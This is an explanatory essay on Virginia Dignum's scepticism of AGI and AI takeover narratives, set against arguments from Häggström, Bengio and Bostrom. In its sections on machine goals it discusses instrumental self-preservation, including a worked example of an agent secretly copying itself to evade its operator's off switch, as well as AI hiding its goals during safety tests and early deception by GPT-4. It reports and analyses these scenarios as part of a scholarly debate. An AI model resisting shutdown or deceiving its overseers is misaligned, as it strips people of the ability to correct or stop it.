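# Virginia Dignum's skepticism of AGI and superintelligence narratives

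## AI as a system of people and technology, 2017 to 2022

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden. She describes AI as "a human-made system embedded in society" in Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), and holds that the people who make and run an AI system are responsible for what it does. She regards artificial general intelligence as an ill-defined goal, and thinks that talk of AI "taking control" hides the people responsible. Her position puts her at odds with many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, who worry that people may one day be unable to correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes.

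Dignum came to these questions from engineering. In her first job in 1986, she developed an AI system to help plan subsidised housing in Lisbon, and it once proposed giving a family a house that was already occupied. In *Leading the way for ethical AI*, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's profile of her, she concludes from this that an AI system is only as good as its data. Her long experience with expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules, led to a doctorate at Utrecht University in 2004. At Umeå University she directs the AI Policy Lab, which studies how policy can manage the effects of AI and how to hold decision-makers accountable for the systems they build and operate. According to the university's *Virginia Dignum*, her research ranges from practical simulations to formal theories of agents and organisations.

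The European Commission appointed Dignum to its 52-member expert group on AI in 2018, as TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018) records. The UN Secretary-General chose her for a new advisory body in October 2023. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) also lists Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the body has included both sides of this argument. Dignum chaired the Technology Policy Council of the ACM, an international association of computing professionals, in 2024–25 and co-chaired it the following year. The OECD's *Virginia Dignum* lists her in its expert group on AI futures.

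Dignum's arguments reached a wider public through *The AI Paradox*, a book published in February 2026, and an essay whose title begins "No, AI will not kill us all", published that September on her site *Thinking in Public*. Much of the groundwork is in older papers about who is responsible when a machine makes a decision.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers have no agreed definition. Superintelligence means intelligence far above that of the best human minds in nearly every field. Both ideas matter to the dispute because companies are trying to build such systems. According to *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can. MIRI's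 researchers expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Their fear concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* features in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), considers alignment the central challenge of advanced AI, ahead of intelligence itself. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such systems would need certain abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a propensity to use them harmfully. Experts disagree considerably about how likely loss of control is.

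*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction between passive and active loss of control. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do the same or because they trust the results. In the active form, the systems get around human oversight or oppose it. Dignum mostly disputes claims about the active form. Her work has a lot to offer on the passive form, since it concerns what people choose to delegate and who answers for the choice.

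### Who answers for a machine's decision

*Responsible Autonomy* (2017), which Dignum wrote at Delft University of Technology, begins with her concession that advances in learning are enabling AI systems to "decide and act without direct human control". Readers of her later work might not expect this. One of her examples is a medicine dispenser that has too little of a drug for two patients. The machine must act, different ethical theories recommend different choices, and there may be no nurse in the room.

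She asks for three things from such a system. Accountability means that people can derive the reasons for a decision from the algorithms and data behind it, including the moral values and social norms the system uses. Responsibility means that a clear chain links a decision to the system's user, owner, manufacturer and developer, and to everyone else whose actions contributed. Transparency means that people can inspect how the algorithms work, what data they use and where the data came from.

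Who is responsible for a machine's decision depends on the design, and Dignum compares several. If a person makes the decision, or supervises the machine as a pilot supervises an autopilot, the user is responsible and needs enough information when stepping in. Designers can instead arrange the surroundings so that the machine never faces a dilemma, as on a smart highway that controls the vehicles on it, which makes institutions responsible. If the machine chooses at random, nobody is accountable or responsible for the choice. The difficult case is what she calls an artificial moral agent, a system that weighs the moral consequences of its options and can explain what it did.

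The 2017 paper is less strict about that case than her later ones. Dignum defines responsibility there as being in charge, or as being the cause of a success or failure. She allows that a machine can be called "the directly responsible entity" in the causal sense, even if its algorithms cannot explain the decision. Yet she concludes that AI systems, being artefacts, are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". The two statements are compatible as far as responsibility goes, since an owner can be answerable for harm the machine causes, just as a dog's owner pays for the damage when it bites someone.

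Dignum's use of "control" is harder to defend. Immediately afterwards, she repeated that systems were starting to act without direct human control, and added that people would not always be able to direct or predict the consequences. So an owner could be fully answerable for a system and still have no way of stopping it, which is the situation that worries the other side. She wrote that the chain of responsibility was getting longer and that the field needed definitions of control and responsibility that could account for a greater distance between people and machines. Nine years later, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the literature on loss of control still lacked a definition of control.

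In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which grew out of a keynote at that year's Web Conference, Dignum flatly rejects the idea that responsible AI gives machines some responsibility and so relieves people and organisations of theirs. She thinks it adds to people's responsibility, because they must answer for the decision to use AI for a given purpose as well as for what the application does. In her view, only the "social component" of the system, meaning the people and institutions in it, can take responsibility. The conclusion repeats the 2017 sentence about owners and users almost word for word, with "tools" in place of "artifacts". Dignum drops the admission that followed it in 2017 and instead refers more mildly to the systems' "potential autonomy". Her moral claim is firmer than in 2017, but she still does not settle the practical question of who can stop these systems.

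### The people out of sight

Dignum explains most clearly in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) why she refuses to treat software as the responsible party. She writes that AI systems are artefacts people make for some purpose. She compares an algorithm to a recipe, which cannot make an apple pie by itself; the result depends as much on the cook and the apples. She argues that the proper object of study is therefore the socio-technical system, the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work and give it its effects. She also worries that if people think of AI as a kind of magic, an all-knowing entity that will either save the world or destroy it, they will conclude that they can do little about it.

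One of Dignum's examples is a system that finds cancer cells in scans. She writes that it can do so only if enough people do the classifying, collecting and maintaining that make it appear, "misleadingly", to work by itself. She does not take the example further, but one could extend it using the 2017 chain of responsibility.

Suppose a hospital buys such a system to mark suspicious scans. Specialists first have to label thousands of old scans as cancerous or healthy, and where they were wrong or disagreed, the system learns their errors. It then gives each new scan a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as suspicious. If ten of 1,000 patients have cancer, a strict threshold might mark 25 scans and catch seven of the cancers, with 18 false alarms, while a looser one might mark 90 and catch nine, with 81 false alarms. Whether catching two more cancers justifies frightening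 63 more patients is a medical and ethical question, which someone at the manufacturer or the hospital answers by choosing the threshold. Later the hospital replaces its scanner, the images look slightly different, and the system gets worse unless an engineer thinks to test it again. Finally, a radiologist looks at each marked scan and decides whether to order a biopsy.

The radiologist sees only a coloured outline on a screen, so the system seems to act alone. If it misses a tumour, the software is a cause of the error in the sense of the 2017 paper. The people who might have to answer for it are the specialists who labelled the scans, whoever chose the threshold, the hospital managers who skipped the new test, and the radiologist who had stopped checking unmarked scans. The example leaves open how to divide the blame among them, and with so many people involved, each can easily blame someone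 else. Dignum looks to law and institutions to address this problem. She points out that existing rules on liability and due diligence already cover AI, and argues that new regulation should focus on outcomes, because it hardly matters whether a system that wrongly identifies someone counts as AI.

She also wrote in 2022 that the system "has no idea" what a cancer cell is. That description fits an image classifier better than it fits later language models, which can explain cancer cells at length. The argument about responsibility does not depend on whether such explanations amount to understanding, because people would still have chosen the labels and the threshold.

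In the same paper, Dignum makes an early objection to the view of intelligence behind superintelligence, though she does not use the word. She writes that standard textbooks present an AI system as an individual reasoner that picks the best means to a given end. She finds this too narrow for machines that live among people, and turns to feminist theory and to Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity rests on connections with others. She adds that biologists gave up the idea of evolution as a ladder from primitive to advanced, while AI researchers still treat intelligence as a single scale that systems climb. The comparison is a fair reason to avoid loose talk of machines "passing" human intelligence, but a weaker reason for reassurance, because a system could surpass humans in many abilities at once, including those that matter for evading oversight.

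### Rules for software that acts

The cancer scan suits Dignum's argument fairly well because nothing happens to the patient until somebody acts on the result. With an AI agent, software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, fewer steps wait for a person to act. Dignum is familiar with agents from her original field, multi-agent systems, which studies groups of programs that have their own goals and must cooperate, compete or bargain.

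Researchers in that field give agents explicit norms, which are obligations, permissions and prohibitions. For example, an agent in an online auction may bid while the sale is open, must pay if it wins, and must not bid on its owner's goods. The designers write these rules in a formal language, separately from the agent's bidding method, so an engineer can check a plan against them in advance and find any breach afterwards. Some researchers went further and built "electronic institutions", computing environments with set roles and procedures. Dignum's 2004 doctoral thesis belongs to this line of work and presents a model of how agents, roles and organisational structures fit together.

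In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum apply the tradition to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They complain that such agents mostly lack explicit norms and pick up social rules, if at all, from their training data. In their example, a university employee who wants to avoid a visitor asks the host's software agent when the visitor will arrive. A traditional agent can distinguish a request to look up information from a request to go and find it out, but an agent that works in ordinary language might write to the visitor and mention who asked.

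The Dignums propose starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model fill in specific parts. The model works out the practical details of a complicated action, and the traditional agent checks that the result is the expected one. If the agent cannot find a suitable action, it asks the user, which they consider better than taking a wrong action that other agents then build on. This keeps a person available to help, but the design works only as long as the simpler, explicit agent can recognise a bad result from the more capable model. The Dignums were writing about the agents of 2025, which they found fragile in long tasks. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that newer models were better at planning and more able to undermine oversight. These changes have made checking harder, and have made explicit rules more valuable where they still work.

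The Dignums write that programming norms as fixed constraints would be easy but would miss the point, because a norm's importance becomes clear when people decide to break it. Everyone accepts that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth, and a secretary who brings coffee to a meeting may refuse to deliver it to the boss's home. Such exceptions are rare and varied, so a model is unlikely to learn them from data, and the Dignums want personal assistants that understand when to obey an order and when to question it. This seems right for ordinary work, but it is awkward for anyone afraid of losing control of AI. An agent that can judge when a rule no longer applies might decide that it no longer has to let people switch it off, and people might then be unable to hold it to account as the police can a speeding driver.

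In *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), Stephen Cranefield, who has written with both Dignums, and Nir Oren ask how a software agent could give an account of its conduct, answer questions about it, face a judgement, and demand the same of other agents. They set aside the accountability of the organisations that develop and deploy AI, which is Dignum's main concern. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it may have to answer. Such an agent could make it easier to trace who was responsible, since it would keep the information an investigator needs. A company could also use it to shift responsibility onto the agent. In her 2022 papers, Dignum holds that the people who chose to deploy an agent must still answer for what it did, even if the agent supplies the explanation.

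## Disputes over machine goals and self-preservation, 2023 to January 2026

In October 2023 Dignum debated AI takeover on a panel with Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology who writes about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he complained that AI ethicists rarely explain why they dismiss this risk from AI, and that when they do, their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He called the debate with Dignum a typical example. His judgment is weak evidence because he was her opponent, and he does not repeat what she said, but he does set out the argument he thinks such critics fail to answer.

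In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues (2023) replied that spring, in *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI*, that the priority should be AI's actual impact, and that alarm about superintelligence or AGI concerned theoretical risks. Baum, Bryson, Dignum and colleagues (2023) made a similar case at greater length in *From fear to action*, with Virginia Dignum coordinating the writing. They accepted that rational debate about AGI belongs in public life, but thought the biggest risk came from fairly weak systems that people develop or use irresponsibly, for example to spread propaganda or to write almost correct code whose errors then spread.

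*From fear to action* ranks loss of control below the other dangers but gives no reason to think it unlikely. Häggström's complaint therefore has some basis, though a short opinion article is perhaps the wrong place to look for a full rebuttal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical case systematically, although the media sometimes cover it extensively.

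### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

Häggström first claims that people can build a machine vastly better than a human at whatever it takes to seize power. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and he thinks it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible design. Engineers can imitate the process and use the brain as a template. His argument assumes that intelligence is a form of information processing. He considers the alternative, that only living things can be intelligent, extremely speculative.

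Häggström adds that such machines may come soon. In 2020 the forecast he respected most gave a median estimate of about three decades. By 2024, many people at and around the leading AI companies expected extreme events within ten years. The ability to do AI research matters most to him, because machines that matched people at it could greatly speed up further progress. He does not claim to know the date, but says it would be reckless to assume that such machines are decades away.

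Even a very capable machine would be harmless if it had the right goals. Here Häggström relies on a framework that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. It distinguishes a system's final goal, pursued for its own sake, from instrumental goals, which help the system reach another goal. According to the "orthogonality thesis", almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. The standard illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which has no reason to spare the people in its way.

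The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. According to Häggström (2021), they held that the premise that AI will surpass people refers to general intelligence, while the premise that it will then be dangerous refers only to instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. They argued that a machine with general intelligence should be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could know that people condemn killing and still give that no weight.

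His answer shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals but leaves open how likely bad ones are. Häggström says that only a minuscule fraction of all possible values give priority to human welfare. That would be alarming if developers picked goals at random, but they train their systems on human writing and judgements, which ought to improve the odds. He also believes that even small departures from human values could be disastrous. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how closely training can bring a system's goals to the intended ones, which is an empirical question.

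The last step in Häggström's argument is that certain instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, including self-preservation, gathering resources and protecting the final goal from change. Self-preservation could therefore arise without anyone programming it. Suppose an AI agent has a week-long job and a 90 per cent chance of finishing if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 72 per cent. If it can secretly copy itself to another computer and cut the risk of interruption to 2 per cent, its chance rises to about 88 per cent. An agent that simply chooses the plan most likely to succeed will copy itself, even if it has no fear of death and the job is a routine one such as sorting invoices.

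Dignum's work contains a possible objection to this reasoning. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, slides for a January 2024 talk, she again criticises the textbook picture of AI as a system that always optimises. She writes that people hold inconsistent beliefs, act out of fairness or to avoid regret, and "don't maximize forever", because good is good enough. An agent built on that model would have less reason to gather endless resources. It would still have a reason to stay switched on until it had done a good enough job, unless its designers also gave it a reason to accept interruption. The objection therefore weakens the argument that a machine would take over the world more than the argument that it would resist an operator.

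Häggström also argues that a language model could act in the world even if it can only produce text, by persuading or deceiving people into acting for it. He cites early signs of deception in GPT-4, including a simulated case of insider trading. He worries most about a system that hides its goals until it is powerful enough to act on them, because it would also behave well in safety tests. He concedes that the framework is not proven like a theorem. In 2024 he was relying mostly on theory and a few isolated experiments; the 2026 incidents involving AI agents would give both sides more to argue about.

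### The letter to the *Guardian*

At the end of 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the *Guardian* that advanced AI models were showing signs of self-preservation in experiments. He opposed giving AI systems legal rights, comparing the idea to granting citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. Dignum replied in a letter that the newspaper printed in January 2026. She warned against anthropomorphism, or ascribing human feelings, intentions or a will to something that may have none.

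Dignum begins with the example of a laptop that warns its owner when the battery is low. The warning helps keep the laptop running, but nobody concludes that the laptop wants to live. This is a good argument against treating self-preservation as a sign of consciousness.

The safety concern remains because instrumental self-preservation does not require consciousness. A laptop's low-battery warning follows a fixed rule written by an engineer, and if the owner ignores it, the laptop switches off. An AI agent with a week-long job has no rule about copying itself, but it can arrive at that plan by comparing possible actions. If the operator blocks one route, it can look for another. People designed the agent too, and they could try to make it reject any plan that interferes with the off switch. Dignum is right that this is a human choice, but it helps only if they know how to do it, and Häggström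 wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for alignment.

Dignum then points out that corporations have rights without having minds, so legal status does not depend on consciousness. This is correct as a matter of law, but supporters of legal personhood for AI can use the same comparison to ask why software should need a mind to own property and sign contracts when a company does not. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations", and that several organisations have pushed similar ideas for years.

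Opponents of AI personhood therefore need a reason that does not depend on consciousness. Joanna Bryson, who worked with Dignum on *From fear to action*, offers one in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026). She argues that if the law gave responsibility to something that a company can manufacture and copy quickly, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". This is close to Dignum's concern with the chain of responsibility, since an owner could avoid responsibility if the law held the software responsible instead.

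The corporate comparison is also relevant to Bengio's fear that rights would stop people from switching a system off. Courts can dissolve a company even though it has legal rights, and a government could in principle let software hold property without giving it a right to keep running. But corporations also show that something without a mind of its own can pursue a goal persistently, sometimes against the public interest. They act through employees, who can refuse or resign, while an AI agent may rely on fewer people who could refuse.

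Dignum objects to the comparison with extraterrestrials because aliens would exist independently of people, whereas people design, train and deploy AI systems. This difference is decisive for questions of blame, since no one on Earth would be responsible for an alien's character, but a company is responsible for releasing a model it has not tested properly. The difference is less helpful for questions of control. Developers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write a large model's behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour they did not intend. Dignum conceded as much about autonomous systems in 2017.

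### What a Turing machine cannot do

Dignum's remaining argument is that AI systems, like all computers, are Turing machines and have the same limits. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Given enough time, it can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. Turing proved that it cannot solve every problem. For instance, no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run for ever.

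More data and faster chips do not remove the limit Turing proved, but that limit does not imply that machines must stay below human ability. People have no general method for telling which programs will stop either. To derive a human advantage from Turing's result, one would have to show that brains can do something useful that no computer can, and nobody has shown this. A system could also be dangerous without solving every problem if it were better than the people trying to stop it at things like planning, persuading and finding flaws in software, and Turing's proof does not rule this out.

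Dignum doesn't seem to believe in such a ceiling either. One of her slides from 2024 reads, "Eventually, AI systems will make better decisions than humans". She uses this prediction as a reason to ask who should decide what AI is for and whose values it should follow. The prediction fits her programme well, but by making it she also concedes much of what Häggström needs for his claim about capabilities.

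The argument is stronger if it is about consciousness, because nobody can explain how following rules for symbols would produce experience, but it is still not conclusive. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a philosopher's commentary on an article by Bengio and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino, points out that people reasonably regard one another and some animals as conscious without knowing how brains produce consciousness. The commentary gives a better reason for doubt, which it calls the "gaming problem": AI developers may have an incentive to make their products show the outward signs of consciousness, and those signs would then be poor evidence.

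### How far Dignum and Bengio disagree

Bengio is in some ways an odd target for a warning about anthropomorphism, because he has given a similar one himself. In their *Science* article, as the commentary quotes it, Bengio and Elmoznino worry that people who see AI systems as conscious will grant them a right to survive, which would make it harder to shut down a dangerous class of systems. They compare this to nuclear disarmament, which is already difficult and would be harder if people claimed that the bombs had rights. They recommend building systems that "seem and function more like useful tools and less like conscious agents". *From fear to action* had said more bluntly in May 2023 that AI systems are products, "not something you can really negotiate with, trust or love".

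Bengio and Dignum both want people to stop treating chatbots as persons. Their views on consciousness differ mostly in that Bengio leaves more open. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* lists him among the contributors to a paper on how to identify signs of consciousness in AI systems, a project that makes sense only if such systems could some day be conscious. Dignum treats the question as irrelevant to regulation. Many researchers would share her caution about present systems. Karim Jerbi, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal, says in Newswav's *Experts give warning about AI consciousness* that current AI feels nothing, and that people forget this more easily as it speaks more fluently.

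The larger disagreement is about what self-preservation would mean in a system that feels nothing. Bengio and Elmoznino write that a system may acquire it "either as a direct or an instrumental goal", and that a sufficiently intelligent one would then try to make sure people could never turn it off. The laptop example does not address the instrumental case. But the commentary on their article points out that their conclusion is too quick, because self-preservation comes in many forms and degrees, and a system with limited abilities and otherwise well-aligned goals might safely have some of it. It adds that making AI look less conscious would not reduce the danger much, because such goals can arise in other ways. Dignum is therefore right that consciousness is a side issue for safety, but this does not resolve Bengio's main worry.

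### Whether fear of AI distracts from present harms

Since 2023, Dignum has claimed that fears about machines with a will of their own draw attention away from the choices people make, and this claim underlies the letter. In the abstract of her talk *Beyond hype and fear*, she writes that AI "is not an autonomous force" but the result of human choices, values and priorities. Other critics went further. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already posing risks.

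The claim is not quite fair to Dignum's opponents. A pause in training is a human choice, and people who ask for one are hardly treating AI as a force of nature. Häggström takes a view much like Dignum's in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, where he agrees with a fellow writer that calling ever more capable AI inevitable is a way of denying one's own freedom and responsibility.

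Häggström's 2024 essay describes two early attempts to measure whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. Grunewald tracked various signs of attention and funding for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year. But so much else happened that year, including the release of GPT-4, that the increase is weak evidence of the letters' effect. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of tackling the problems that AI ethicists study. Häggström considered neither study conclusive.

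Stronger evidence came from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how serious they would be, depending on the experiment.

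The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. The table shows the changes compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

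| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

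Only one result suggested distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In May, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred. The larger June experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce this result. Participants in every June group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore evidence against the simple version of the distraction claim, in which readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias.

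Dignum's version also concerns governments and funders, and there is less evidence about them. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly, but a minister drafting one bill or a foundation with one budget has to choose between them. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from following years of news coverage. Häggström himself says the effect could go either way. If the total amount of attention is fixed, one field gains at the other's expense, but alarm about AI could also increase the total and benefit both. Some work serves both causes. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them face the same obstacle, because the companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

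## The case against AGI as a goal and against inevitability, February to July 2026

Dignum's book *The AI Paradox* came out on 17 February 2026, a month after her letter to the *Guardian*. In the letter she disputed what some experiments meant. In the book she disputes several AI companies' goal of building AGI. In a January essay also called *The AI Paradox* (2026), she explains that she organised the book around paradoxes because predictions about AI age badly, whereas some tensions last however good the technology becomes. For example, the more decisions people hand to machines, the more they depend on human judgement.

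### The superintelligence paradox

The paradox in the title is that each new thing AI can do makes it clearer that nothing can replace human intelligence. According to *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review by the writer Ben Tarnoff (2026) in *The Nation*, Dignum grants that AI is good at analysing data, logical reasoning and language. She thinks it struggles with creativity, empathy, moral judgement, complex reasoning and the relationships between concepts. She concludes that however advanced AI becomes, it will never fully replace distinctively human traits.

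This claim is hard to test if the list of human traits can change. Dignum describes a similar problem in the book's third chapter, *The Intelligence Paradox*, on the theme that "AI is what AI cannot do". People once considered chess programs, spam filters and digital maps AI, and now see them as ordinary software. Chess also once seemed a mark of human intelligence. Anyone who removes an ability from the list each time a machine acquires it will always find that AI highlights what is left. But Dignum's list names particular abilities, so later results can count against it.

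In chapter seven she argues, as Tarnoff quotes her, that the pursuit of AGI keeps revealing that "true superintelligence lies in human cooperation". Her main reason is that human intelligence evolved through communication and group living, so she thinks companies hoping to build a single system that knows and does everything have misunderstood what intelligence is. She prefers smaller, specialised models that people use in their work on their own terms. Such models would also weaken the few companies that can afford to train the largest ones.

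The way human intelligence arose does not rule out other routes to intelligence. Language models never lived in groups, but they learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote to inform, persuade and correct one another. Tarnoff calls them "a composite of human culture". A single model may therefore have absorbed much of what human cooperation produced without taking part in it.

Dignum also compares the hope of matching human intelligence to the idea that aeroplanes will soon lay eggs because engineers keep improving how they fly. The comparison is a good objection to the expectation that a machine will acquire every human trait. But aeroplanes were built to carry things quickly over long distances, and they have long done that better than birds. Companies want AI to do paid work, and researchers like Häggström fear that it will be good at planning and persuasion. Neither the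 goal nor the fear requires AI to have every human trait.

Tarnoff's main objection is about control. He quotes Dignum's statement that "since we build it, we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices", and replies that people can make something without understanding it. Engineers can open up a car to see how it works, but the developers of a language model cannot say precisely why it gave a particular answer. Dignum left this gap between responsibility and control open in 2017. Tarnoff does not worry about AI killing everyone, yet he wants stricter limits than she does. She compares regulation to brakes, which let cars go faster, while he would confine AI to certain uses.

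### An artificial god

Dignum explained her objections to AGI as a goal more fully in a July 2026 podcast interview with the Carnegie Council, a non-profit that works on ethics in international affairs. She said the term is difficult to define, although companies present AGI as the answer to every problem. She said they imagine one machine that does everything better than people and without needing them. She called this an "artificial god" and added that people have always tried to create a god somehow.

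The religious comparison describes how companies sell AGI and has little bearing on whether they can build it. Her complaint about the single machine that needs nobody is more substantial, because it points to a commercial aim. Tarnoff argues that investors can earn an acceptable return on generative AI only if it puts large numbers of people out of work. If so, companies have a financial reason to replace workers rather than assist them, and a better understanding of how human intelligence evolved will not dissuade them.

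Dignum said that if AGI means a system more intelligent than any one person, it already exists, because two people together are more intelligent than either alone, and a society that cooperates well is more intelligent still. She would rather use AI to help people coordinate, so that people and machines are more capable together than separately.

### Three definitions applied

Whether cooperating people count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares an AI system with a well-educated adult. It divides thinking into ten equally weighted broad abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and the storage of new long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

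Suppose we compare a team of five researchers developing a new drug (a chemist, a biologist, a doctor, a statistician and a programmer) with Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest AI models publicly available in late 2026.

| Definition | The five researchers | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent than any one person (Dignum) | Yes, if the comparison is with each member | Yes in some fields, with no clear overall answer |
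| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No, because they lack the skills for most jobs | No, on the evidence of freelance work |
| Matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes on ability, but they are not an AI system | Only if it has no serious gap in any of the ten |

The researchers do best under Dignum's definition, partly because it is ambiguous. Together they know more than any one of them, but a single brilliant chemist elsewhere might still solve their problem first. The AI model is hard to judge by this definition because "more intelligent" assumes a single scale of intelligence, and Dignum argued in 2022 that there isn't one. The team fails OpenAI's definition because it lacks the breadth to also fly aircraft, draft contracts and repair boilers. The scored definition is the strictest about gaps. GPT-5 scored zero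 for storing new long-term memories, so full marks on the other nine abilities would still have left it at 90 per cent.

Dignum is therefore right that people use the term for different things. But each definition is clear enough to settle most cases, and the team meets hers only because she leaves out the word "artificial". That word matters a great deal in practice because a company can start another thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the computers to run them, while educating another five researchers takes decades.

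### Cooperation among people and among machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already counted groups as a form of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people, in practice, cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves as more are added or they are better organised.

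Bostrom sets a much higher standard for collective superintelligence than Dignum does. The group must vastly outperform every existing system, including today's companies and universities, in many general fields. He would therefore agree with her that superintelligence can come from cooperation, but not that people have already achieved it.

Groups are also less effective at work that people can't split up and do at the same time. In the summary's example, someone searching the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed would take a tenth of the time, but ten people would be only a little faster than one. Large organisations can plan intelligently over months and still react no faster than the employee who happens to be there.

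One reader who commented on the summary had tried to measure how well science grows, using four lists of significant advances. He estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000, and he blamed poor organisation. Another reader, a physicist, replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Counting advances cannot show which of them is right. If poor organisation is the main obstacle, Dignum has a strong case for spending more on coordination, because the gains could be enormous even without better machines.

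But machines can cooperate too. Bostrom expected digital minds to have particular advantages in cooperating, since people could duplicate them freely, the copies could share goals, and some could share memories. Dignum comes from a field that studies how programs cooperate and bargain, so it is surprising that she criticizes AGI mainly as a solitary machine. If cooperation produces the highest intelligence, thousands of cooperating copies of a capable model are a reason to take superintelligence more seriously.

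She has a possible answer in *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* (2026), an essay she published five days before the book. She writes that AI systems "do not participate in moral communities" and that human intelligence depends on shared norms. This is a good reason to doubt that a group of AI agents would treat people well, but a weaker reason to doubt that the group would be effective. An effective group that might not treat people well would alarm anyone worried about losing control of AI.

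### What AI has done without an agreed definition

People can measure what AI does without deciding whether to call it AGI. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Clients had paid people to do these projects, so the rise is a fairly direct sign that AI can replace some kinds of paid labour.

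The index results do not conflict with everything Dignum has said. She told Umeå University in March 2026 that AI "can replace tasks" but "cannot replace being human", and the index measures tasks. Most of the projects still fell short of professional quality. But the distinction between tasks and being human is little comfort to a freelance designer, whose clients pay for finished work, and it does not limit how many tasks AI will take over.

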